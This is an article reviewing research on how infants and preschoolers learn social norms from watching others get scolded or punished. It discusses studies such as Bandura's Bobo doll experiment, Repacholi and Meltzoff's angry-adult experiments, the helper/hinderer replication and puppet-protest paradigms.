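# How children and adults learn norms from watching third-party punishment and protest

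## Norms, sanctions and how researchers test what an observer has learned

Every human society has norms, shared standards of what people in a given group and situation ought or ought not to do. Children have to learn a great many of them, and one way is by watching what happens to other people. A person who sees an adult scold, correct or punish someone else can learn something about the act without having tried it. Developmental psychologists, social psychologists and economists all study this kind of learning, mostly with different methods and sometimes with different ideas of what counts as having learned a norm.

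Suppose a four-year-old girl is spending her first morning at a nursery when a boy puts a wooden block on the window sill. The block stays where it is and hurts nobody, and the girl has never heard that putting blocks there is wrong. A teacher says sharply, "No! Not there!" The girl keeps away from the sill for the rest of the morning.

An observer who sees a teacher scold a boy for putting a block on the sill may learn that this teacher gets angry about blocks there and is best avoided when there are blocks about. The observer may learn that anyone who puts a block there gets scolded. Or the observer may conclude that people ought not to put blocks there, and that the boy did something wrong.

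While the teacher is watching, the girl will behave the same way whichever of these she has learned. The differences appear later, for example when the teacher goes home and an easygoing assistant takes over. If the girl only wanted to avoid the teacher, she no longer has a reason to hold back. If she expects a penalty, she will hold back until she is sure that nobody can see her. If she has accepted a rule, she has a reason to leave the sill alone even in an empty room, though she may still break the rule. And if another child walks up with a block, only a girl who has accepted a rule has any reason to object.

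The observer could learn all of this at once, or start with one lesson and end with another. Schmidt and Rakoczy's (2023) review of the developmental research, *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, describes a family of theories in which children progress roughly from noticing acts that make "me/Dad frown" to noticing acts that make "us" frown.

### What counts as a norm

In the nursery, the boy is the transgressor, the teacher is the enforcer and the girl is the observer. A sanction is any unfavourable response to an act. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists sanctions ranging from correction, disapproving body language and open criticism to gossip, ostracism and physical violence. Protest is a spoken or gestured objection to what someone is doing, such as "That's wrong!" Researchers call punishment by the victim of an act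 second-party punishment, and punishment by someone the act did not harm third-party punishment. The teacher is a third party, but she would have been a second party if the boy had thrown the block at her.

Researchers use the word "norm" for two things. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, a paper on littering, separated descriptive norms, meaning what most people do, from injunctive norms, meaning what people approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict, as in a park where most visitors drop litter but most also dislike it. A scolding is evidence about both, since it suggests that at least one person disapproves of the act and that at least one person does it.

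Schmidt and Rakoczy reserve the word "norm" for standards about what ought to happen. Going to the bakery on Saturday mornings may be usual, but it is not a norm, because nobody does wrong by staying at home. On their account, norms have four features. A norm sets a standard of correctness against which people can measure an act. It has force, meaning that it gives people a reason to act beyond fear of coercion. It is general, so the rule about standing in line in a grocery store holds for any customer in any store. It also depends on context, so a player may use a hand in handball but not in football. A norm can be both general and context-dependent because it can hold for everyone within its range and for no one outside it.

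These features help to sort out what the girl may have learned. Learning to avoid the teacher falls short because it concerns only one person's temper. Learning to expect a penalty can be general (anyone who does it gets a scolding) and can depend on context (on the sill, not on the table), like drivers' expectations about speed cameras. But it lacks the standard and the force. A girl who merely expects a penalty has no grounds for thinking that the boy made a mistake, except perhaps in getting caught, and she has no reason to hold back once the penalty is gone. So an experiment in which children generalise a prohibition to new people and places does not by itself show that they accept a rule.

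Schmidt and Rakoczy draw the same distinction between descriptive and normative expectations. A descriptive expectation that turns out wrong should be revised, just as a forecaster should revise a forecast when the rain doesn't come. When someone violates a normative expectation, that person is at fault. If someone pushes to the front of a queue, the people behind object to the person rather than conclude that they were mistaken about queues. If the girl's expectation is only descriptive, she could be surprised when no scolding follows a block on the sill, and still not think that anything was wrong.

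Researchers disagree about how much a child must grasp to count as understanding a norm. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) require that the child consider what others expect of her, not merely what would serve her own goals, and that she recognise a rule that is in place, as opposed to the arbitrary orders of someone in charge. They also discuss a more demanding definition, simplified from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, under which a norm exists when most people know of a rule and prefer to follow it if they believe that others follow it and expect them to do so. A child could object to a broken rule without having any such beliefs about other people's expectations.

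Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, prefers to define the subject by behaviour: complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them. She objects to definitions in terms of rules because nobody knows what a rule in the head is, and if it means something like an inner sentence, the definition assumes what research is supposed to find out. On her account, children begin with general-purpose learning processes, which many species use for many other purposes, and develop specifically normative thinking later, through dealings with other people. If she is right, a toddler may learn from a scolding in much the same way as from any other unpleasant consequence, and come to accept the rule only afterwards. Schmidt and Rakoczy think the evidence shows a basic understanding of norms at two or three years. Much of this disagreement is about what each kind of test shows.

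### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is to watch what children do, as the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget did with games of marbles in the 1930s. But as Schmidt and Rakoczy explain, a person can act in accordance with a rule without following it. A toddler who happens to push a pawn forward one square has made a legal move without knowing anything about chess. Sanctions make behavior even harder to interpret. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, point out that mere adherence doesn't show whether people are committed to a norm or just want to avoid sanctions. The girl's morning away from the window sill could be explained either way. Researchers can improve the test by sending the enforcer out of the room. A child who still holds back is probably not just avoiding punishment by the teacher, though researchers can't easily be sure that a small child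 believes no one will find out.

Interviews can reveal more about what an observer has learned. The researcher describes an act, asks whether it is okay, how bad it is and why, and may ask whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. In such studies, preschoolers have judged hitting to be more serious than breaking a classroom convention, and its wrongness to depend less on what an authority permits. The question about authority can help identify a child who has only learned what annoys the teacher, but it is not decisive, because many real rules do depend on what the teacher says. Interviews also cannot be used with infants, and Schmidt and Rakoczy think they mostly measure what children know about common norms, without directly testing whether children understand that norms are binding. A child who answers "not okay" may only mean that people get told off for the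 act.

The third method is to have someone else break the rule, usually a hand puppet worked by an experimenter, and record whether the child steps in. This method distinguishes the three lessons most clearly. A child who stays away from the sill may be protecting herself, but self-protection doesn't explain why she would tell a puppet "You're not allowed to put that there". Nobody was about to scold her, and any penalty would fall on the puppet. She does have a reason to speak if she has learned a rule that applies to the puppet as much as to her. In the view of Jensen and colleagues, children can use other people's sanctions to learn what their culture treats as normative, but these reactions explain only why children adhere to norms. They think the motive for enforcing norms must come from concern for others and for the group.

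Spontaneous enforcement is therefore the best evidence of the four, but it can still be explained in other ways. Brandl and colleagues examined the standard procedure, in which an adult teaches a new game and a puppet announces that it will play, then does something different. They offer three rival explanations for a child's "No, it doesn't go like this!" The child may be objecting that the puppet disobeyed the adult, helping a puppet that seems unable to play properly, or reacting to the mismatch between what the puppet announced and what it did. The child's words do not show which explanation is right, because a small child may say "wrong" about anything she did not expect. They conclude that protest can support the claim that a child understands a norm but cannot prove it on its own.

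This verdict seems fair, but only up to a point. In most protest experiments, the puppet also does the same thing in a setting where it is not a mistake. Children protest much less there, so they are not simply objecting to whatever looks odd. Some experiments also leave out the announcement, which removes the mismatch. The explanation from authority is harder to rule out, and it matters most when the child has just watched an adult scold someone. The child may then be standing in for the absent teacher, or just copying the scolding, as children copy many other things.

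Children may not need to see a sanction to infer a norm. Schmidt and Rakoczy use the phrase "promiscuous normativity" for young children's readiness to assume a rule on very little evidence, such as one deliberate act by a stranger. If the teacher had said nothing, the girl might have decided that blocks belong on the sill. To find out what the scolding added, researchers need a second group of children who see the same act pass without comment.

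Infants cannot answer questions or protest when a puppet breaks a rule, so researchers measure how long they look at an event, assuming they look longer at what they did not expect. Researchers may also record which of two characters an infant reaches for, or how far the infant's pupils widen. Schmidt and Rakoczy hold that such measures cannot, even in principle, separate descriptive from normative expectations. An infant who looks longer when a transgressor goes unpunished may expect a scolding as one expects a dropped cup to hit the floor, without thinking that it ought to happen. Looking time can therefore support the claim that infants expect a penalty, and reaching can show whom they like or are wary of, which bears more on whether they avoid an enforcer. Neither measure shows that infants have learned a rule, though both may detect abilities on which an understanding of rules later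 builds.

### Why silence proves little

A child's silence is much weaker evidence of what she has learned than her protest is. A child who says nothing may not understand the rule, but she may also be shy, not care, or be waiting for an adult to deal with it. When Brandl and colleagues repeated the standard game experiment, many children first looked to the adult who had taught the game, and began to intervene when the adult ignored them. In another of their studies, 97 per cent of 37 children aged three to five answered questions about the traffic-light rule correctly, yet only five spoke up when a toy figure crossed on red. Counting protests alone would have suggested that most of these children did not know the rule.

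A low rate of protest among two-year-olds is therefore weak evidence that they lack norms. Comparisons between societies have the same problem, because children may differ in how freely they correct others rather than in what they think. Silence is useful evidence mainly when similar children protest in one condition but not in another that differs in a single respect.

### Victims and bystanders

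What an observer can learn may also depend on who does the sanctioning. In *The source of punishment matters*, Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020) argue that a bystander's punishment should be more informative than a victim's. Victims may punish for revenge or to stop the offender from doing it to them again, and people who have themselves cheated a partner punish a cheat much as honest people do. A bystander has no injury to avenge, so if she gives something up to punish, the likeliest explanation is that she disapproves of the act. Observers should then infer that others disapprove of it too, and perhaps that it is uncommon. For example, if a teacher scolds a boy for hitting her, a girl who is watching learns that the teacher dislikes being hit, whereas a scolding for hitting another child suggests a rule against hitting.

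Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, found in money games that victims punish much more strongly than third parties do. An observer who judged how wrong an act was by the harshness of the punishment might therefore learn most from victims, whose motives are more mixed than those of third parties.

The argument is a hypothesis, and it has weaknesses. Bystanders may punish because they want to look virtuous, because they dislike the transgressor or, like the teacher, because it is their job. Much depends on legitimacy, meaning how far the observer believes that the enforcer punishes fairly and for good reasons. Chen and colleagues themselves cite work in which punishment stopped conveying any norm when third parties profited from it. Reasoning about motives is also fairly sophisticated, and an adult might manage it where a three-year-old would not.

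Watching a bystander punish someone could also make observers behave better without their accepting any rule. If people punish acts that did them no harm, a cautious observer will expect punishment from more people. To tell whether observers have accepted a rule or only fear punishment, an experimenter has to let them act where nobody can punish them.

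## What infants and young children copy and expect after seeing someone scolded

The classic experiment on watching someone else get punished was about aggression rather than norms. In the early 1960s, the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura showed 66 nursery-school children, half of them boys, a film of an adult attacking a Bobo doll, an inflatable clown that rocks back upright when hit. The film had three endings. Some children saw a second adult praise the attacker and hand over sweets, some saw the second adult scold and hit the attacker, and the rest saw no consequences. Each child then spent ten minutes in a room with a Bobo doll and other toys while observers counted how many of the attacker's acts and phrases the child copied.

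Children who had seen the attacker punished copied less than those who had seen the attacker rewarded or face no consequence. Bandura (1965), in *Influence of Models' Reinforcement Contingencies on the Acquisition of Imitative Responses*, reported that the differences in copying between the endings came mainly from the girls. Accounts differ on how the reward and no-consequence groups compared. *Albert Bandura*, a University of Texas at El Paso teaching page, groups them together, whereas Adams (1971), in *A test of the "contiguity" and "generalized imitation" theories of social modeling*, puts the reward group ahead. If the teaching page is right, children responded to an attack that drew no comment much as they did to one that was praised.

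In the second half of the experiment, an adult offered the children stickers and juice for each of the attacker's acts they could reproduce, and the difference between the groups disappeared. The children who had seen the attacker punished had learned the acts as well as the others, but had copied fewer of them before the rewards were offered. Bandura concluded that children can learn an act just by watching, and that what happens to the model mostly affects whether they perform it. This contradicted an older theory that children learn by imitation only when somebody rewards them for imitating.

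Adams found the same pattern in 36 kindergarten children, though their reason for holding back was different. He first rewarded half of them for matching an experimenter's choices in a game with lights. All of them then watched a man on television attack a Bobo doll, and the man was neither rewarded nor punished. The children who had been rewarded for matching were more aggressive than the others during eight minutes of play. Once Adams offered treats for showing what the man had done, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

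A child who does nothing after watching a scolding may have learned a lot, including how to do the forbidden thing. But Bandura's experiment doesn't show what held the children back. The stickers added a reward, but offering them also meant that an adult was now asking to see what the attacker had done. A child who feared a penalty could then safely comply, and so could a child who thought the attack was wrong, since demonstrating a bad act for an adult is not the same as committing it.

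Many children of nursery-school age already know that hitting is wrong, so the punishment in the film may have reminded them of that rule or shown them that it also applied to clown dolls. To test whether a scolding can teach a new rule, researchers need an act that no child would already think wrong.

### An angry adult and a new toy

Repacholi and Meltzoff (2007), in *Emotional Eavesdropping*, used such acts with 18-month-olds. Each infant sat on a parent's lap across the table from a friendly experimenter, who had three odd objects: a plastic dumbbell that came apart with a pop, a cup that collapsed when she pressed on it, and a box that buzzed when she poked a button with a stick. She showed the infant one of these acts twice. Then a stranger, introduced as Nina, came in and sat down with a magazine. The experimenter said "Nina, look at this" and repeated the act.

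In the neutral condition, Nina commented in a matter-of-fact voice. In the angry conditions, she frowned and snapped at the experimenter that this was aggravating and annoying. Repacholi and Meltzoff chose words that infants of this age would not usually understand, so that the infants had to rely on her face and tone of voice. The experimenter answered calmly, and Nina snapped once more. The exchange lasted about seven seconds. Nina then went quiet and put on a neutral face. The experimenter placed the object in front of the infant, said "Here", and waited 20 seconds. She repeated the procedure with the other two objects, so each infant got a copying score from zero to three.

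In the first experiment, with 96 infants, Nina either left the room after her outburst, while the experimenter waved her goodbye, or stayed in her seat with her face in view during those 20 seconds. In the second, with 72 infants, she always stayed, but either swivelled her chair to face the infant or turned her back and read.

| Nina while the infant had the object | Acts copied, out of 3 | Seconds before first touch |
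|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: had been angry, in view | 1.69 | 4.9 |
| Experiment 1: had been neutral, in view | 2.28 | 0.7 |
| Experiment 1: had been angry, out of the room | 2.78 | 0.4 |
| Experiment 2: had been angry, facing the infant | 1.67 | 3.0 |
| Experiment 2: had been neutral, facing the infant | 2.33 | 0.8 |
| Experiment 2: had been angry, back turned | 2.71 | 0.6 |

Infants who saw Nina get angry at someone else copied less and hesitated longer, but only when her face was in view. If she had left or turned away, they copied nearly everything. In the first experiment, they copied slightly more than infants who had a calm Nina present, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Repacholi and Meltzoff suspected that a silent stranger is a little off-putting even when she has not been angry, so they trained Nina to look more friendly and interested in the second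 experiment.

The infants' restraint is impressive for their age, since many were smiling and reaching for the object before Nina spoke, and the experimenter had shown them three times how much fun it was.

### Fear, forgetting and other explanations

Repacholi and Meltzoff doubt that the infants were simply frightened of Nina, because coders who rated the infants' faces without knowing what each infant had seen found no more distress in the angry conditions than in the neutral one, either during the outburst or afterwards. This makes fear a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a mildly wary infant may sit still and stare rather than frown. Infants looked at Nina for longer if she had been angry. In the second experiment they also looked at their parent for longer when an angry Nina faced them than when a neutral one did, though only for about half a second. Both kinds of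 looking could be signs of wariness, but they could equally come from infants checking whether Nina was about to get angry again.

Lingering fear cannot explain the results, though, because it should have persisted after Nina turned her back. Emotional contagion, the idea that infants caught her bad mood and lost interest in playing, fails for the same reason.

Infants might also have copied after Nina left because, without her there to remind them, they forgot her outburst. Repacholi and Meltzoff cite an earlier finding that 14-month-olds remembered for an hour which of two objects an adult had disliked, although the adult had gone. Their second experiment is better evidence against forgetting, because infants copied freely once Nina had turned away, even though she was still sitting nearby. Forgetting could explain this result only if infants need to see her face to remember the outburst,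 which is possible but seems somewhat contrived.

Infants with an angry Nina in view may have been too slow to finish the act in 20 seconds, so Repacholi and Meltzoff recalculated the second experiment using only the trials in which infants had at least 15 seconds left after first touching the object. Infants still copied less often with a formerly angry Nina facing them (54 per cent of these trials) than with a neutral Nina (74 per cent) or when her back was turned (85 per cent).

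Simple association is harder to dismiss than Repacholi and Meltzoff allow. They argue that infants who had merely linked the act with something unpleasant would have avoided it whether or not Nina was looking. But animals and people readily learn that an act has bad results only when some signal is present. By 18 months, most infants have had plenty of chances to notice that adults tell them off when facing them but not when facing away. An infant could combine that experience with Nina's outburst and behave as these infants did, with no idea of what Nina could see or why she minded. The learning processes that Heyes thinks children start with would be enough to produce this behavior.

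In a later study from the same laboratory, *Infants' Understanding of the Link Between Visual Perception and Emotion*, Repacholi, Meltzoff and Olsen (2008) kept Nina's face towards the infant throughout and varied only her eyes. In one experiment she looked either at the infant or down at her magazine, and in another her eyes were either open or closed. Infants held back when she was watching, but her earlier anger made no difference when she was reading or had her eyes shut. So infants were not reacting to an unpleasant face as such. Repacholi and colleagues conclude that 18-month-olds expect her to get angry only if she can see them. That is a natural reading, but the results don't settle whether infants think about what she sees or have learned to expect trouble when open eyes are directed at them.

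### One person's temper or a rule

Either way, the infants' behaviour fits better with their having learned something about Nina than something about the act. If they had concluded that people ought not to pull dumbbells apart, they would have had some reason to hold back even after she left, and one would expect them to copy at least a little less in her absence than in the neutral condition. Instead, copying was close to the maximum.

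Repacholi and Meltzoff describe the infants as treating the act as "forbidden" or "bad". "Forbidden" could mean that Nina gets angry if she sees the act, which the infants plainly picked up on. It could also mean that the act is wrong, for the experimenter or for anyone else, but nothing in the copying scores supports the claim that the infants saw it that way.

The scores do not rule it out either. People of all ages sometimes break rules they accept when they think nobody is looking, and 18-month-olds have limited self-control with a popping toy in front of them. The experiment also gave infants good reason to doubt that there was a rule. The friendly adult who had performed the act three times did not apologise for it in most of the exchanges, and then handed the object over. An infant who followed this would have seen two adults disagree, and the one who liked the act controlled the toys.

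Neither of the 2007 experiments tested what happens if the angry adult leaves and a second stranger, who has seen and said nothing, sits down in her place, like the easygoing assistant in the nursery. They therefore cannot show whether the children were avoiding one enforcer or expecting a penalty in general.

The limited evidence from younger infants suggests that they learn about the angry person rather than a rule. Repacholi, Meltzoff and colleagues (2014), in *Infant, Control Thyself*, found that 15-month-olds take account of whether a previously angry adult is watching. In *Infants' Generalizations About Other People's Emotions* (2016), Repacholi, Meltzoff and colleagues reported signs that infants of this age expect an adult who got angry about several acts to get angry about a new one as well. This expectation can help an infant stay out of trouble, but it is nearly the opposite of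 learning a rule, because an infant who puts the outbursts down to the adult's bad temper has less reason to think that the acts were wrong.

Ten-month-olds may not learn how wary to be of a stranger from other people's exchanges. Repacholi and Meltzoff describe an older study in which mothers spoke warmly or neutrally, either to their infants about a stranger or to the stranger. The mothers' tone affected how wary the infants were only when the mothers spoke to the infants.

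An infant who sees a scolding has to work out what it is about. Nina might have been angry about the pulling, the dumbbell, or the experimenter. Repacholi and Meltzoff think that infants linked her anger to the act, because they refused to touch the object in only 19 of 96 trials in the first experiment and 6 of 72 in the second. But infants were also slow to touch it, which suggests that they linked the anger partly to the object. The girl in the nursery has the same problem. She can at least learn from "No! Not there!" that the place matters, while an infant who doesn't know the words would have only the teacher's face and where she is looking.

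### When the group does one thing and says another

Somewhat older children can weigh a reaction against other evidence and may give it little weight. In *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, children saw four people get a toy out of a device one way and a fifth person do it another way. The first four then reacted to the fifth with approval, disapproval or indifference. What the group did mattered more to the children than how it reacted. If they had cared mainly about the group's approval, they should have copied the fifth person more after approval and less after disapproval.

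The experiment sets a descriptive norm against an injunctive one, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Four people using a method is also evidence that the method works, so a child who wants the toy has a reason to use it however anyone reacts to the fifth person. The two norms also conflict only when the group applauds the fifth person but keeps using its own method, since disapproval of her would favour the group's method too. Still, the experiment is a useful corrective to designs like Nina's, in which the child has little to go on except one adult's reaction. In a real nursery, the girl can also see where the other children put their blocks.

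### Whom infants expect to be punished

Other studies test what infants think should or will happen after someone behaves badly. They show infants puppets or cartoon figures and measure the infants' looking and reaching. Several suggest that infants connect bad behaviour with bad treatment well before they can talk.

Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues (2011), in *How Infants and Toddlers React to Antisocial Others*, showed infants a puppet that had either helped or thwarted another puppet. The puppet then dropped a ball, and one character gave it back while another took it away. Five-month-olds reached for the giver whether the puppet had been helpful or unhelpful. Eight-month-olds reached for the giver when the puppet had been helpful, but for the taker when it had been unhelpful. Toddlers in the same study gave treats to the helpful puppet and took them from the unhelpful one. Kanakogi and colleagues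 (2017), in *Preverbal Infants Affirm Third-Party Interventions That Protect Victims from Aggressors*, found that six-month-olds preferred a character that stepped in to protect a victim over one that did not.

If these results are right, infants do not simply avoid anyone who treats another badly. This matters for learning from sanctions because an observer who disliked every enforcer would be unlikely to take the enforcer's side. But the infants in these studies had already seen what the target did, so they did not need to infer from the taker's behaviour that the target had done something wrong.

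Fairness studies have the same structure. DesChamps, Eason and Sommerville (2016), in *Infants Associate Praise and Admonishment with Fair and Unfair Individuals*, reported that infants of 13 and 15 months linked scolding with people who had divided things unfairly. Of these studies, this one is closest to the nursery scene because the sanction is a telling-off. However, the infants may simply have matched an unpleasant voice to a person they already found unpleasant.

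Meristo and Surian (2014), in *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents*, showed ten-month-olds one cartoon figure hitting or robbing another that had earlier divided things either equally or unequally. Infants looked longer when the target was the unequal divider. Infants are usually assumed to look longer at what surprises them, which would mean that they did not expect the unfair figure to be harmed. That would be odd if infants expect wrongdoers to be punished. They might instead have looked longer because the event interested or satisfied them. The study is fairly good evidence that ten-month-olds tell the two cases apart, but it is less clear what they expected.

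Stavans and Baillargeon (2019), in *Infants Expect Leaders to Right Wrongs*, studied who infants expect to step in. They showed 120 infants aged 17 months a group of three toy bears. One bear brought two toys for the others to share, but one of them took both. The first bear then either took a toy back and gave it to the bear that had none, or approached each of the other bears and did nothing. If earlier events or the first bear's appearance had marked it as the leader, infants looked longer when it did nothing. If it was the others' equal, they looked about equally long at both endings.

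The strength of this study is that it compares a leader with an equal. Infants seem to have had expectations about a role, not just about toys ending up evenly spread, since that would apply whoever spread them. This could later help a child judge which scoldings to take seriously, as a teacher's "Not there!" presumably counts for more than another toddler's.

All of these studies test what response infants expect to an act they already know is wrong. To learn a norm from a sanction, an observer has to do the reverse and infer from the response that an act is wrong, when she had no earlier reason to think so. A child may know that people who hit get scolded and still draw no conclusion about blocks on window sills when somebody gets scolded for putting one there. To draw one, she would also need to believe that adults don't often scold people for harmless things, which the infant studies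 do not test. Nina's experiments do start with a reaction to an innocent act, but the infants' behaviour gave no sign that they had inferred a rule.

Schmidt and Rakoczy object that looking time cannot separate "will happen" from "ought to happen", and their objection applies with some force to the experiment with the bears. Stavans and Baillargeon take their result to mean that infants ascribe responsibilities to leaders, but infants also regularly see large, powerful people break up squabbles over toys. An infant who had noticed this would be surprised by a leader who stood by, without thinking that the leader had failed in a duty. A reaction directed at the leader who failed, like toddlers' correction of other people's mistakes, would be harder to explain this way.

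### Punishment by infants

Kanakogi and colleagues (2022), in *Third-Party Punishment by Preverbal Infants*, gave eight-month-olds a way to act against a wrongdoer. An eye-tracker followed each infant's gaze on a screen, and when the infant looked at one of the figures, a stone fell and crushed it. After watching one figure attack another, infants looked at the aggressor more than they had before, and so brought the stone down on it more often. The five experiments involved 120 infants, and three of the experiments controlled for other reasons infants might look at an aggressor.

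The method is ingenious, but infants also look at things that interest them, as an attacker might, so looking at the attacker need not be an attempt to punish. The controls make mere interest a less likely explanation. To conclude that the infants meant to punish, we would also have to show that they understood that their gaze released the stone and looked in order to release it. They could have understood the connection without looking for that purpose.

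If Kanakogi and colleagues are right that eight-month-olds want aggressors to suffer, the motive to punish comes very early, perhaps before children have learned much from seeing others punish. But the infants in these experiments saw no enforcer, so the study provides little evidence about what infants learn from watching one. Infants could also want to see an aggressor crushed just because they dislike it, without having learned a norm.

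### The helper studies and a large replication

Much of the interest in infants' moral judgements goes back to *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007), which reported that infants prefer a helper to a hinderer. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes struggle to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it down. When infants could reach for one of the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Studies of how infants feel about punishers build on this idea, because infants can hardly approve of someone who treats a wrongdoer badly unless they can tell who the wrongdoer is.

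Later attempts to repeat the finding had mixed success, so 37 laboratories on five continents ran the hill experiment together, with a procedure and analysis fixed in advance. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that the laboratories tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, of whom 567 gave usable data. Just over 49 per cent chose the helper, as expected if they were choosing at random. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 56 per cent chose the one that pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance.

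This is strong evidence against an effect as large as the one first reported, at least in this task. Infants may still have a smaller preference, or develop one later. The replication also didn't directly test the ball-and-puppet studies, the bears or the falling stone, which used other events and mostly other measures. But some of those studies had similarly small groups and also measured which character infants reached for, and findings of that kind now need a large replication before anyone relies on them heavily. One example is the claim that eight-month-olds prefer those who punish wrongdoers, which would require more of infants than the preference that 37 laboratories did not find.

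The evidence that 18-month-olds adjust their behaviour to someone else's scolding is much firmer than the evidence that infants half that age approve of the scolding. The eavesdropping experiments tested infants about a year older than the youngest in the hill studies and measured whether they performed a specific act. In all four experiments that Repacholi and her colleagues published in 2007 and 2008, infants behaved differently when an adult who had earlier been angry was watching. The four experiments came from one laboratory and used the same objects and nearly the same script, so a replication elsewhere would be useful.

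## Experiments in which preschoolers see a rule enforced and then enforce it

After seeing a stranger snap at someone, eighteen-month-olds held back while the stranger could see them, but they gave little sign of having learned more than that the stranger was bad-tempered. Slightly older children can show more of what they have learned, because they can tell other people off. If the girl in the nursery hears the teacher say "No! Not there!" and later says it to another child, she is doing more than keeping herself out of trouble. Most experiments on whether children do this use a procedure from Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello's *The Sources of Normativity* (2008).

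### A puppet that plays the game wrongly

In their first experiment, an adult showed a child a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end, a building block, and two pieces of wood that fitted together to make a small bat. The adult pushed the block across the board with the bat until it dropped into the gutter, and called this "daxing". The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, but treated this as a mistake. After the child took a turn, a hand puppet named Max, operated by a second experimenter, came in, announced that he was going to dax, and tipped the board.

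In the control condition, the adult presented pushing and tipping as equally good things to do and did not name a game. Max said only that he was going to show the child something, and then tipped the board. A child who preferred pushing would have as much reason to object here as in the game.

The researchers sorted the children's objections into two kinds. Normative protest used the language of rules ("No! It does not go like this!"). Imperative protest only told Max what to do or not to do ("Take the stick!"), which might just express what the child wanted. The 24 three-year-olds used normative protest more often when Max made a mistake than when he did not. The 24 two-year-olds did not reliably do so, but their total protest, normative and imperative combined, was also higher when he made a mistake.

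In a second experiment, every child learned a game, and only Max's announcement varied. The three-year-olds' game was to put building blocks into holes in a wall. Players could do this only when a block used as a die came up blue. Max said either that he would dax too or that he would rather build something, but he built something either way. Three-year-olds objected mainly when he had said he would dax. Two-year-olds, who learned a simpler game, showed the same pattern only in the imperatives they used.

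The children seem to have understood that the rule bound only people who were playing, though a child who merely expected Max to do what he said would show the same pattern. Children do comment on such mismatches. In the traffic-light story that Brandl and colleagues used, 15 of 37 children commented when a toy figure said it would cross the road but crossed the yard instead, compared with five who commented when a figure crossed on red. The basic finding does hold up, though. When Brandl and colleagues acted out the daxing game with miniature figures for 32 children aged three to five, 15 objected in normative terms, about the same rate as in the original study.

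A child who uses normative words is not always accusing someone of breaking a rule. Brandl and colleagues discuss a Turkish study in which a puppet either played a game wrongly or couldn't play it properly because its hands were tied. Toddlers offered the tied-up puppet more help, but directed no less normative protest at it.

The procedure partly measures boldness. Before the games, Max makes practical blunders, such as forgetting a tool he needs, so that children get used to correcting him. Rakoczy and colleagues found that children who corrected more of these blunders also protested more in the games, even after controlling for age. So children who protest more after watching an adult enforce a rule may have learned something about the rule, or that it is fine to speak up.

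### When an adult enforces the rule first

In the 2008 experiments, the adult explained the game but did not tell anyone else off. Hardecker and Tomasello (2017) added enforcement in *From imitation to implementation* to find out where children's own protests come from. They tested 120 two- and three-year-olds. Some saw an adult demonstrate an action and enforce it as the norm, while others saw only the demonstration. The enforcing adult corrected either the child or someone else.

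At both ages, children who had seen enforcement protested more against the act the adult had corrected, and it made no difference whether the adult had corrected them or someone else. With 120 children split across two ages and several conditions, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the result suggests that children can learn as much from a correction aimed at someone else as from one aimed at them. If so, each child in a nursery of twenty would have many more chances to learn.

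Among children who had seen the demonstration but no enforcement, two-year-olds rarely protested, whereas three-year-olds did so quite often. When someone broke the norm in a new way, three-year-olds objected to that too, but two-year-olds protested only against the act they had seen an adult protest against.

### Copying a protest or learning a rule

Hardecker and Tomasello think that two-year-olds enforce norms when they have had the chance to imitate enforcement, while three-year-olds already understand the norm from a variety of cues. This leaves open how much the two-year-olds understood. They might have learned only a routine, such as "when somebody does that, say no", much as toddlers learn to say "bye-bye" when someone waves. Through the general-purpose learning that Heyes describes, a child could also discover that certain words make people stop, and use them without any idea that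 the act is wrong.

Copying is a threat to the protest method. Protest is better evidence than obedience that a child has accepted a rule, because self-protection can't explain protest, but copying might. A child who repeats a scolding may have accepted the rule or may have picked up a way of talking.

In the new-act test, the three-year-olds were probably not just copying, because they had not seen anyone object to that act. They must have had some idea of what people were supposed to do and noticed that the act did not fit it. They may still have copied the adult's manner or words.

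The test is less decisive for two-year-olds than it looks, because a child would fail it whether she was only copying or had accepted a narrow prohibition. If a teacher says "No! Not there!" about blocks on the window sill, a girl who then objects to blocks on the sill but not on the piano has understood the teacher correctly. To object to the new act in the experiment, a child had to infer from the adult's correction that there was one right way and that every other way was wrong. A two-year-old might infer only that the corrected act was wrong.

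The control condition from the 2008 study would help distinguish these explanations. If the puppet announces that it isn't playing and then does the punished act, a child who has learned a routine should still object, while a child who has learned a rule of the game should not. The two-year-olds in the 2008 study told these situations apart without having seen anyone tell another player off. So it seems unlikely that two-year-olds need to see a rule enforced before they can grasp it.

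Even younger children will correct others if an adult makes the rule clear. *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2019) reports two experiments with 60 infants each. In the second, an adult showed each infant a pair of toys, such as a pig and a horse, and a platform with two boxes. She told half of the infants that the pig "must" go in one box and the horse in the other. She told the rest that each animal could go in either box, and then chose a box for each. After the infant had a turn, the adult turned away, and a puppet put the animals in the opposite boxes.

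Infants who had heard "must" corrected the puppet in 26 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for the others. They pointed to the right box, moved the animal to show the puppet, or said things like "No! In there!" The two groups did not differ in how often they copied the adult's placements, or in how often they put an animal back without addressing the puppet. So infants in both groups seem to have preferred the adult's placements, and hearing "must" affected only whether they corrected the puppet.

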